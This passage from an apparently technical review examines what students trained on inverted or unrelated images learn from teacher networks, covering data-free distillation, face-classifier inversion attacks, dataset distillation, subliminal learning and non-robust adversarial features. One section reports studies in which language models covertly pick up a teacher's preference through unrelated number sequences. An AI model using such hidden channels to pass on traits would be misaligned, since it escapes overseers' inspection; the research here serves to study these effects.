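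A few students did better than the same network trained on real data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a transformer that learned from a ResNet reached 74.59% accuracy, compared with 73.80% when trained on real data. The student also had the teacher's guidance, while the comparison network trained from scratch, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the synthesised images were better than photographs.

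Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, took almost the opposite approach and used nothing from the teacher except its outputs. Without access to the weights, they couldn't compute a gradient, so they estimated it by making small random changes to the image. If J(x) is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the chosen class, the estimate is the average of

[ J(x + σu) − J(x) ] / σ · u

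over eight random directions u, where σ is 0.01. If a change in some direction raises J by 0.002, that direction gets a weight of 0.2. The search starts from a smooth colour gradient and usually continues until the teacher's confidence reaches 0.999.

On MNIST, their student reached 97.40% accuracy, compared with 99.04% for the same network trained on real digits. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-34 teacher reached 87.97% with 40,000 synthesised images and 91.32% with 200,000. Stopping each search at a confidence of 0.6 reduced the accuracy with 40,000 images to 82.45%.

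These figures show that a student can learn well without the stored statistics, which had seemed necessary from DeepInversion's results. Yin and colleagues' student reached only 30% without them, using the same pair of designs on the same dataset. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't use the statistics either, but they made the random changes coarse and smooth, which is itself a prior. They also rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered the images during training and ran every altered version through the teacher, which produced 8 million outputs from 40,000 images. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

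The reported accuracies probably slightly overestimate what someone without real data could achieve, because that person would not know when to stop training. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the student on the real test set after every pass and reported the best result, which they describe as standard practice. Similarly, He and colleagues reported the best validation accuracy.

### Classifiers trained on inverted faces

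Privacy researchers use a similar test to measure how much an attack has extracted from a face classifier. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting introduced the *knowledge extraction score* in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023). They invert the target network, train a surrogate classifier on the resulting faces, and test it on the target's real training photographs. The score is the share of these photographs that the surrogate assigns to the right person.

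With 50 faces per person made by the PPA attack, the scores were 61.2% for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub and 59.8% for one trained on CelebA. Guessing would score below 0.2%, so the faces clearly contain a good deal of information about who each person is.

The surrogate scored lower on photographs of the same people that were not in the target's training set, at 58.7% for FaceScrub and 50.6% for CelebA. It had seen neither these photographs nor the target's training photographs. If the two sets are equally difficult, the 9-point gap on CelebA suggests that the inverted faces partly reflect the particular training photographs, as well as what the people look like in general. The same kind of gap appeared for CelebA networks of two other designs.

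The knowledge extraction score can be high even when the faces are unrecognisable or the evaluation model rejects many of them. When Struppek and colleagues applied the BiDO defence to the FaceScrub network, the evaluation model's acceptance rate fell from 94.3% to 45.4%, but the knowledge extraction score only fell from 61.2% to 59.3%. A surrogate can learn from imperfect faces if those made for each person differ consistently from those made for other people.

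Selecting the most convincing faces may lower the score. One run skipped PPA's usual final step, which selects the faces on which the target stays most confident. The evaluation model accepted only 83.3% of the faces from that run, but the score was 78.6%, compared with 61.2% for the standard set-up. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack also chose its starting points from a larger pool in that run, but greater variety among the faces would explain the higher score. Small differences in the score don't mean much, because an apparent repeat of the standard set-up scored 67.7%.

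The score, like a student's accuracy, depends on what the method can extract. Struppek and colleagues trained another FaceScrub network with *negative label smoothing*, which penalises any confidence in the wrong classes. It still recognised 91.5% of test photographs, but its knowledge extraction score was 16.5%. The network must have learned far more about the faces than the surrogate could learn from the attack's images.

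The surrogate may also have learned something about images before training on the synthesised ones. Unless stated otherwise, the networks in this study started from weights trained on ImageNet. *CALoR* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which used a different attack, reported a score of 72.7% when both the target and the surrogate started from ImageNet weights, and 91.8% when both had first trained on a large collection of celebrity faces. Because both networks were changed together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the target's earlier training on faces and how much from the surrogate's.

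### What the student must have got from the teacher

These results show that information about the classes reaches the student. The digit experiment with hard labels shows this most clearly, because the researchers used no outside image model and the student had no other source of knowledge about digits. If someone had swapped the teacher's outputs for "7" and "4" before the synthesis, the student would have learned the swapped labels.

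The images in that experiment must also have carried some of the information. Each label just named a class, so the student could classify real digits only if the synthesised sevens differed from the synthesised fours in some way that real ones do too. But the experiment doesn't show whether that difference was the shape of a seven or a pattern that only a convolutional network would pick up.

It is even less clear where the students with the best results on photographs got their information, because they also learned from the teacher's full outputs, and some learned from its internal maps or from text about the classes. Their accuracy reflects all of these sources together, and the images may account for only a small part of it.

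## Could the teacher's labels carry the knowledge instead of the images?

The labels can often carry the knowledge. A new network can learn to classify photographs by training on abstract computer graphics, or on crops of a single picture, as long as the teacher labels every image. The student's ability still comes from the teacher, but the images can't show what the teacher has learned, because they weren't generated from it. This seriously weakens the argument from downstream accuracy for easy tasks. It matters less for hard tasks, where the student learns very little from images without suitable content.

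### Copying a function point by point

A classifier is a function, and running it on an image gives the function's value at one point. In distillation, training adjusts the student's weights until its outputs match the teacher's at many points. If the points are varied enough, the two functions should also be close between them, whatever the images show. Researchers call this view of distillation *function matching*.

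The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for DeepInversion's students, with the class scores divided by a temperature τ before the softmax.

Suppose the teacher gives an image scores of 5 for cow, 3 for horse and 0 for sheep. At τ = 1 its probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the hard label is "cow". One student gives the same scores, and a second swaps the scores for horse and sheep. With the hard label, both students have a loss of 0.13, because they give "cow" the same probability. With the soft label, the loss is 0 for the first student and 0.34 for the second. Raising τ to 5 changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, so the less likely classes have more influence on training.

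If the teacher is simple enough, a student could learn to match it from images of pure static. Suppose each class score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, plus a constant. The difference between the cow and horse scores then depends on 3,073 unknown numbers, and each exact soft label gives one equation for them. Almost any 3,073 images of static would be enough to calculate the difference for every image, including photographs. A hard label gives only an inequality, so the student would need many more images to estimate the difference closely.

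A deep network behaves like different weighted sums in different parts of the input space, so its outputs on static may reveal little about how it tells dog breeds apart.

### Graphics, coloured shapes and noise

Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, trained ResNet-50 teachers on six collections of photographs, then used the teachers' labels for up to 50,000 other images to train ResNet-18 students that started from random weights. Some of these images were abstract graphics rendered by 1,089 short programs, with a lot of colour and texture. Others showed randomly arranged circles, squares and triangles in plain colours. The rest were noise, with each pixel drawn at random to match the average and spread of the colours in the original photographs.

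The researchers didn't optimise any of these images for the teacher, but they did run them through it first and select roughly equal numbers for each class it predicted. The table gives the accuracy on real test photographs.

| Task | Teacher | Student, original photographs | Student, graphics | Student, shapes | Student, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.48% | 95.98% | 94.02% | 92.08% | 69.24% |
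| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 97.80% | 98.60% | 98.45% | 98.05% | 54.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.45% | 78.35% | 73.27% | 66.02% | 22.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 65.66% | 67.14% | 56.89% | 28.03% | 5.37% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 91.39% | 86.80% | 72.59% | 42.19% | 3.43% |
| Models of aircraft | 91.27% | 89.62% | 69.21% | 40.71% | 1.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the abstract graphics were about as useful as images synthesised from a teacher. A ResNet-18 student trained on them with a ResNet-34 teacher reached 93.79% accuracy. Four data-free methods that Frank and Davis list for the same pair of networks reached between 82.40% and 95.19%, and Yin and colleagues reported 93.26% for DeepInversion. A student's 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that its training images contained anything that abstract graphics lack.

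This explanation is weaker for harder tasks. Noise was far less useful for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and for breeds and aircraft it was hardly better than guessing. The graphics worked better, but on the three hardest tasks students trained on them still scored 10 to 20 points lower than those trained on the original photographs. All these students had labels from the teacher, so the differences between them must come from the images. Frank and Davis suggest that the shapes do better than noise because they contain lines and corners, and that the graphics do better still because they add texture and variety.

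The images also have to draw a wide range of answers from the teacher. Photographs of aircraft were worse than noise for teaching CIFAR-10, at 11.39%, presumably because the teacher called most of them aeroplanes. To measure this, the researchers counted how often the teacher predicted each class and computed

H(p) / H(uniform)

where p is the share of images in each class and H is the entropy. The ratio is 1 if the teacher predicts all classes equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one. It was 0.116 for the aircraft photographs and 0.939 for the graphics. When the researchers made small changes to the aircraft photographs that moved them across the teacher's class boundaries, the student's accuracy rose to 88.14%. The scenes were still aircraft, but the teacher's answers to them now covered the other classes.

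The number of labels also matters. The researchers randomly distorted and blended the images during training, and the teacher labelled every new version, so 400 passes through 50,000 images produced 20 million labels. Without the distortions and blending, the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 31.84% with the graphics and 87.33% with the original photographs. A student can therefore learn the same function from far fewer labelled examples when they are original photographs.

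Poor coverage may also explain why Yin and colleagues' students reached less than 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on images optimised for the class score alone, while students trained on noise in the later study reached 69%. Images that the teacher classifies very confidently have soft labels that are almost hard, and they may all come from a small part of the input space. But the two studies also trained their students differently, which may explain part of the gap.

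### One photograph of a city

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, went further and took all the training images from a single picture. They cut it into thousands of overlapping pieces, which they rotated, skewed and recoloured. The teacher gave each piece a set of class probabilities, and a student with random starting weights learned to match them.

Students trained on one picture reached 94.14% on CIFAR-10 and 73.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.26% and 78.06% for students trained on the original photographs. The ImageNet experiment used a photograph of a busy city, which shows almost none of the 1,000 classes. A student much larger than its ResNet-18 teacher reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 69.5%.

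The choice of picture made a large difference. Crops of a noise image gave 69.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19.50% on CIFAR-100, close to what Frank and Davis later found for noise. On ImageNet, noise gave 0.1%, the same as guessing. Pictures with a lot of detail generally worked better than sparse ones. So the labels can pass on the teacher's knowledge of pandas without a picture of a panda, but only if the images activate enough of the features the teacher uses.

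The fine detail of the soft labels mattered more on ImageNet, the harder task. When the student received only the teacher's top answer, its accuracy fell from 93.32% to 91.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet.

More complex teachers were harder to copy. A ResNet-50 student reached 66.2% on ImageNet when it learned from the ResNet-18, but only 55.5% when it learned from another ResNet-50. Frank and Davis found something similar with a vision transformer that was 98.54% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its student reached 83.30% after the usual amount of training on graphics, and training three times as long added more than 7 percentage points. This fits function matching, since a more complicated function should take more data points to copy.

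Asano and Saeed also made class visualisations of a student trained on the city picture. The images for "panda" and "lifeboat" looked very similar to those from a network trained normally on ImageNet, although the student had never seen either object. The researchers compared only a selection of images, and by eye. Still, a generic image prior is unlikely to add a panda by itself, so the student must have learned something about pandas from the teacher's labels for pieces of the city picture. The visualisations are evidence about the student's behaviour, but they don't show what was in its training data.

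### How useful are random photographs?

Researchers in *dataset distillation* try to replace a large training set with a few synthetic images per class. One of their methods, SRe2L, grew out of data-free distillation. It inverts a trained classifier much as DeepInversion does, using the stored batch-normalisation statistics. The classifier then produces a soft label for each of 300 altered versions of every image.

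In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) replaced the synthetic images with randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and kept the same labelling procedure. They compared the results with those for random photographs with ordinary hard labels. All the students were ResNet-18s.

| Images per class | Random photographs, hard labels | Random photographs, soft labels | SRe2L images, soft labels |
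|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 54.3% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 28.2% | 54.7% | 52.8% |
| 200 | 37.8% | 57.7% | 57.0% |

At ten images per class, soft labels raised the accuracy of students trained on random photographs by 22 points. Replacing those photographs with SRe2L's synthesised images then lowered it by 4.5 points. A student's accuracy of 21% therefore isn't good evidence that the SRe2L images contain much information. They could still be informative, because random photographs are real examples of the right classes and so a demanding baseline.

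Qin and colleagues also tested the effects of images and labels separately for a single class in Tiny ImageNet. When they removed every photograph of the class but kept its probabilities in the soft labels of all the other photographs, accuracy on that class fell only a little. When they instead kept the photographs of the class but set its probability to zero in the labels of all the other photographs, a student trained with one image per class never recognised that class. With 50 images per class, the student was beginning to catch up.

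The second condition was harsher than it sounds, because with so few images the best labels came from a teacher stopped early in its training. In one example, such a teacher gave its highest probability for a German shepherd, 2%, to "bison". A label like that gives the student little information about which class the photograph belongs to. The first condition is more convincing, because the student recognised a class it had never seen, using only the probabilities the teacher assigned to that class for images of other things.

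Other comparisons also favour random photographs. *DD-Ranking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods that work on ImageNet. With ten images per class, all seven did worse than random photographs with the same kind of labels, and SRe2L was 15.6 points behind. Part of that gap comes from the test, which tuned the learning rate for the random photographs but used each method's published rate for its own images. Noise with soft labels also did better than guessing.

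Optimised images can be much better for training than random ones when the task is small and there are few images. On CIFAR-10 with one image per class, Qin and colleagues found that the best method reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for random photographs with soft labels. *DD-Ranking* also found large advantages on CIFAR-10 for several methods that use only hard labels. These results show that a few images can hold a lot of useful information. But the methods use the original dataset to optimise images for training a new network, so the results don't show that inverting a finished classifier produces such images.

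More recent work has confirmed the main result. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that random photographs with soft labels did better than all existing methods of SRe2L's type on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) found that with soft labels, even carefully selected photographs were not convincingly better than random ones. Yet most ImageNet studies in this field still have a teacher relabel every altered copy of every image during training, according to *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026).

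### Taking the soft labels away

If soft labels carry most of the knowledge, removing them should show how much the images contribute. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran this test on ImageNet with hard labels in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Dataset Distillation via Diffusion-Driven Selection*.

| Images per class | SRe2L images | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 7.3% |
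| 50 | 3.2% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 41.0% |

At ten images per class, the SRe2L images gave 1.4% accuracy. Guessing would give 0.1%, and Qin and colleagues measured 21.3% with soft labels. The training procedures differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Most of the SRe2L students' accuracy evidently depends on the teacher's labels.

The images may be too similar to one another, so this doesn't mean that the classifier had little to reveal. Zhong and colleagues blame a lack of diversity, which they attribute to a search that uses only the classification loss. The figures partly support this explanation. Going from 10 to 100 images per class added 34 points for random photographs but less than 3 for the SRe2L images, as one would expect if the extra images were near-copies of the earlier ones.

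Similarity within a class can't be the whole explanation, though. With one image per class, there are no others in the class for it to resemble, yet the SRe2L images still gave only 0.2%, compared with 1.1% for random photographs. Both figures are small, but the gap is larger than the reported variation between runs. The SRe2L images probably also differ from photographs in ways that lead the student to learn the wrong features. Diversity isn't enough either. Another method, D4M, produces varied images with a text-to-image model but reached only 4.6% at ten images per class. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to many of its images not matching their labels.

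Real image content seems to help most with hard labels. Dey and colleagues tested nine methods with hard labels and found that only one, RDED, reliably did better than random photographs on ImageNet. RDED uses a classifier to select crops of real photographs and joins them together, rather than synthesising pictures from noise.

Soft labels can't explain the success of Nikolaidis and colleagues' hard-label students on MNIST. But hard labels can also work when the images don't resemble their class. Frank and Davis also trained a CIFAR-10 student on the abstract graphics using only the teacher's top answer for each, and it reached 91.68% accuracy. A graphic that the teacher labels "cat" looks nothing like a cat, yet the graphics with that label must share something with each other and with real cats. The information is in the pairing of image and answer, and a person looking at the images alone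 may not be able to find it.

A useful control for photographs would train one student on the synthesised images and another on unrelated images, keeping the teacher, number of labels and distortions the same. Running it with both soft and hard labels would show how much of the students' accuracy came from the images, for instance in the work of He and colleagues. Measuring each student's agreement with the teacher would be a further check.

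### Learning digits from outputs that ignore them

A student can even learn a task from teacher outputs unrelated to that task, if both networks start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their digit experiment, each network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training includes no digit images, digit labels or digit outputs from the teacher, but it classifies more than half of the test digits correctly.

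Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The average accuracy was 55.28%, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The extra outputs change during the teacher's training because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights as it learns the digits, and let J record how strongly each extra output responds to each weight on some noise image. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the untrained student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

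Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step can't point away from the change the teacher made. Suppose there are just two weights, both starting at 0, and learning the digits moves the teacher's to (2, 1). If an extra output is the sum of the two weights, the student finds that its own output is too low by 3 and raises both weights equally, to (1.5, 1.5). It has not recovered the teacher's weights, but it is much closer to them than before. With different starting weights, the hidden units in the two networks have different roles, so the same adjustment no longer leads towards the teacher's solution.

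Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar result for the digit scores. If teacher and student each take a single training step, copying the extra outputs can't move the digit scores against the direction that reduces the error. This isn't guaranteed over longer training, because the networks drift and training examples interfere with each other. In their experiments, the student reached 75.16% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52%, about the level of guessing, when it didn't. The effect disappeared when they froze the shared layers.

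Kitkana and Arora showed that the alignment persists over many steps and causes the learning. The cosine between the direction that copies the extra outputs and the direction that improves digit classification averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each update that would have helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before.

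Noise worked better than real digits in Li and colleagues' experiments, apparently because it activates more of the network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) instead treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it produces the training data. On this view, only a student with the same random structure can trace the outputs back to the change that caused them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied language models that pick up a preference, such as a love of cats, from number sequences written by a model with that preference. They attribute most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, and argue that the effect rarely passes between different models because each represents concepts differently.

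Subliminal learning can't explain most of the student experiments on images, because the students didn't share the teacher's starting weights. Frank and Davis, and Asano and Saeed, gave their student networks their own random starting weights, and Yin and colleagues trained their ImageNet student from scratch. Nikolaidis and colleagues' larger student also did well on MNIST, and it couldn't have shared the teacher's starting weights because its design was different. A student of the same design could share them by accident if the researchers used the same random seed for both networks, but this is easy to avoid.

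The effect is more of a concern when teacher and student start from the same pretrained model. Morris and colleagues trained the original language model on passages labelled by its fine-tuned version. They selected passages whose gradients pointed towards the fine-tuned weights, and this kind of alignment produces subliminal learning. Some of the accuracy gain could therefore come from text that has little to do with the task, and the gain might shrink if a different model trained on the same passages. The knowledge extraction score for inverted faces could have a similar problem when the surrogate has the same design and pretrained weights as the target. The risk there is probably smaller, because the surrogate learns people's names from the faces and doesn't copy the target's outputs.

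## Could hidden patterns, dataset artefacts or generic features produce the same accuracy?

All three could. When a student learns from reconstructions with hard labels, the images must carry some of the information, because the labels only name classes. But that information may be a pattern people can't see or an artefact of how the photographs were collected. A student that already has good features may need only a hint about which class is which.

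### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from images that all seem to be mislabelled. They first trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph x, they picked a target class t and looked for an altered image x′ that the network would assign to t:

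minimise L(x′, t) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 0.5

L is the classification loss, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the largest allowed change were spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each would change by about 0.009, or about two of the 255 steps of brightness. An altered photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog. The researchers gave each altered image the hard label t, trained a new network only on these images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

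One version of the experiment used a random target class. The other always used the next class in the list, so every dog image was labelled "frog". A repeat of the experiment used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad groups.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
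| Altered photographs, each class labelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because the new network was right four times as often as guessing. A network that had learned what the animals in these images look like would call dogs frogs and get nearly every test photograph wrong. When Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, the new network scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the tiny alterations than on the visible animals.

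They then made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers hardly change when images are altered this slightly. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. The alterations were no longer useful, so it had learned the visible animals under the wrong names.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to *non-robust features*. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose a faint texture has an average of 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. The texture helps to classify ordinary photographs, but the attack brings its average down to −0.2, so the texture then points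 to the wrong class on average.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to model inversion. For each training photograph, the researchers took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity as the training photograph in the layer before the class scores. They gave the result the training photograph's hard label. The reconstructions mostly still looked like the unrelated photograph when made with a standard network, but looked like the training photograph when made with an adversarially trained one. The table gives the accuracy of new networks trained on each set of reconstructions.

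| Network used for the reconstructions | Search started from an unrelated photograph | Search started from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.68% | 45.60% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.40% | 84.10% |

A network therefore learned slightly better from reconstructions in which people cannot recognise the class (88% accuracy) than from those in which they can (85%). These accuracies alone would not have shown which set people could recognise. The images contain more information than typical class visualisations, however, because each one reproduces a network's response to a particular photograph.

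The starting image mattered a lot with the standard network, even though it was unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the images made from noise were too unlike real photographs. If so, a prior can raise a student's accuracy by making the images more like photographs, without making the class easier to see.

### Where did the patterns come from?

The journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. In one of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the new network was learning from another model's errors, a form of distillation. To show this, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, used it to relabel the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy.

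This works because a network's errors reflect the cues it uses. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A student network can learn that association from the error and will then label many real frogs correctly. The researchers accept the term "distillation", but reply that it supports their view, since a student could do well on new photographs only if the features it learned were useful there.

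They also doubted that a deep network could be copied from its outputs on arbitrary inputs alone, and cited a failed attempt that used random noise. That argument is weaker now because Frank and Davis trained a CIFAR-10 student to 69% accuracy with noise, although they used a very large number of soft labels.

Wallace's experiment shows that altered pixels aren't necessary, but it doesn't explain the result with random targets. With random targets, the labels were unrelated to the photographs until the researchers altered the pixels, so everything the student learned about the classes came from those alterations.

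The alterations could still contain faint traces of features that people can see. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1 towards the target class. If targets are chosen at random, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, at 1.1, and half are dogs, at −0.9, so their average is 0.1. Images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A student could learn from this small difference that high values mean cats. If the labels are always swapped, the cats labelled "dog" are at 0.9 and the dogs labelled "cat" are at −0.9, so a student that used this feature would wrongly learn that high values mean dogs.

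Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model using only these features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the images with random targets, and 6.81% after training on those with fixed targets. Guessing gives 10%. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With random targets, visible features could therefore account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing, or about a quarter. Goh calls this a weak lower bound and concludes that the result with fixed targets is better supported. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed targets partly to rule out this kind of leak.

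Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found alterations that fool a network but teach a student nothing. The method minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(f_i, x′, y) over ten other networks f_i

so the altered image has to fool the network f while the other ten still recognise the original class y. These images fooled f 99.3% of the time, but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, against 82.5% for the usual kind. A student trained on them with shifted labels scored 2.8% on real photographs, compared with 33.2% for the usual kind.

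A student trained on unaltered photographs with shifted labels would also score close to zero, so these alterations added almost nothing useful for the target class. They may even have strengthened the original class, since the second term rewards that. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean to claim all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also point out that students learned little from the same alterations that failed to fool other networks, as their account would predict.

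One advantage of downstream accuracy is that a student's success shows that the class images contain more than quirks of the network they were made from. The images can contain both those quirks and patterns that other networks would learn from the same photographs, but only the shared patterns can help a student classify new photographs.

Researchers still disagree about what the hidden patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are related to robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the original experiments tested the usefulness of non-robust features only in supervised image classification. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), at least some adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features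 than they have neurons, so an attack can affect one feature through others that share its neurons. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps Nakkiran's distinction and treats "adversarial bugs" as blind spots of a particular set of weights. These disputes are about where the patterns come from and don't change the accuracy the students reached.

### Reading a class image by eye

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They add that using priors to make explanations clearer hides features the network uses.

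A clear class image could still be partly right about what a standard network has learned. Their adversarially trained network, which can make little use of non-robust features, classified 90.83% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.25% for the standard one. So the photographs contain enough robust information for fairly high accuracy, and a standard network probably uses some of it. A class image could show that part correctly and leave out the rest, but it can't show how much the network depends on each.

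The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine. If a class image for "cat" has ears and whiskers, and a student learns to recognise cats from such images, the student could still have learned mostly from an invisible pattern in them. Nor does an image have to be recognisable to people to be useful to other networks. Nikolaidis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images meant little to people, but other networks could use them. Similarly, two networks may accept a face reconstructed by model inversion even though a viewer doesn't see the person in it (a Type I adversarial example).

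### The watermark on the cartons

A dataset artefact may mislead even when it is visible. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact there. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that networks use this watermark to recognise cartons. They added a similar watermark, with characters that mean "shortcut", to every photograph in the validation set. A ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, from 48%, while its accuracy on all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the networks they tested, accuracy on all classes fell by an average of 10.7 points.

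The problem extends beyond cartons and ImageNet. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks and found that Chinese watermarks also affect the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In one network, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that carton photographs often also have a web address or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. According to *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), 15% to 20% of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset have watermarks, and classifiers have used them to recognise horses.

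Suppose a class image for "carton" shows a box with blurred characters across it. If the characters are there because they raise the carton score, the image is like the empty meadow for "cow" in that it misrepresents the class but accurately shows the network's cues. A reader could correctly suspect from it that a watermark can make the network label a goldfish "carton". Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted class images for this kind of discovery.

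The characters could also come from the prior. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP. An image generator trained on such pictures might add a watermark when asked for a carton, even if the classifier ignored watermarks. The image could look exactly the same if the classifier did rely on them, so the only way to tell would be to test the classifier itself, for example by adding a watermark to photographs.

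Other artefacts come from the search, such as checkerboard patterns or the plain green backgrounds of DeepInversion's images. If these differ between classes, a student can learn to use them to tell the classes apart. But real photographs don't have the same patterns, so this would normally lower the student's accuracy on real data. Such artefacts might help explain why some students do badly, but not why others do well.

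### Why an ordinary test can miss an artefact

None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so a student that learned to rely on it gains no accuracy there. It also loses little, because cartons are one of a thousand classes, and getting every carton wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

An artefact in the training photographs raises the test score if the test photographs share it. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes an experiment on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, in which some photographs of one class had a short red line in the corner and some of the other class had a blue one. One test set had the lines as in training, one had the colours swapped, and one had no lines. We can compare two idealised students on these sets, one that looks only at the line and guesses if there isn't one, and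 one that looks only at the object and is right 90% of the time.

| Student | Lines as in training | Colours swapped | No lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the line | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Uses only the object | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On the first test set, the student that knows nothing about the objects does better. It would also do better on more photographs of the same kind, because the line and the class always go together in them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) states the general result that shortcuts can't be identified from the training distribution alone, because two different causal structures can produce exactly the same data. To find the artefact, somebody has to suspect that the connection exists and then test on images that break it. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) did this for chest X-rays by adding a symbol for each diagnosis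 during training, then testing on images in which the symbol appeared only on patients without the diagnosis.

Near-duplicates between the training and test data cause a related problem, because a network can classify a test photograph correctly by having memorised a near-duplicate of it. A small number of them has little effect on overall accuracy. If 5% of the test photographs have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a network classifies all of those and 90% of the others correctly, its accuracy is 90.5% instead of 90%.

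A student trained on reconstructions is not shown the training photographs that nearly duplicate test images. It can benefit from them only if their details reach it through the teacher or through an image generator trained on the same dataset. A comparison network trained on the real data benefits directly, so near-duplicates would usually make the student look worse. They are a poor explanation for the success of students like those of Nikolaidis and colleagues, who used no outside image model.

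### Pictures reconstructed from brain activity

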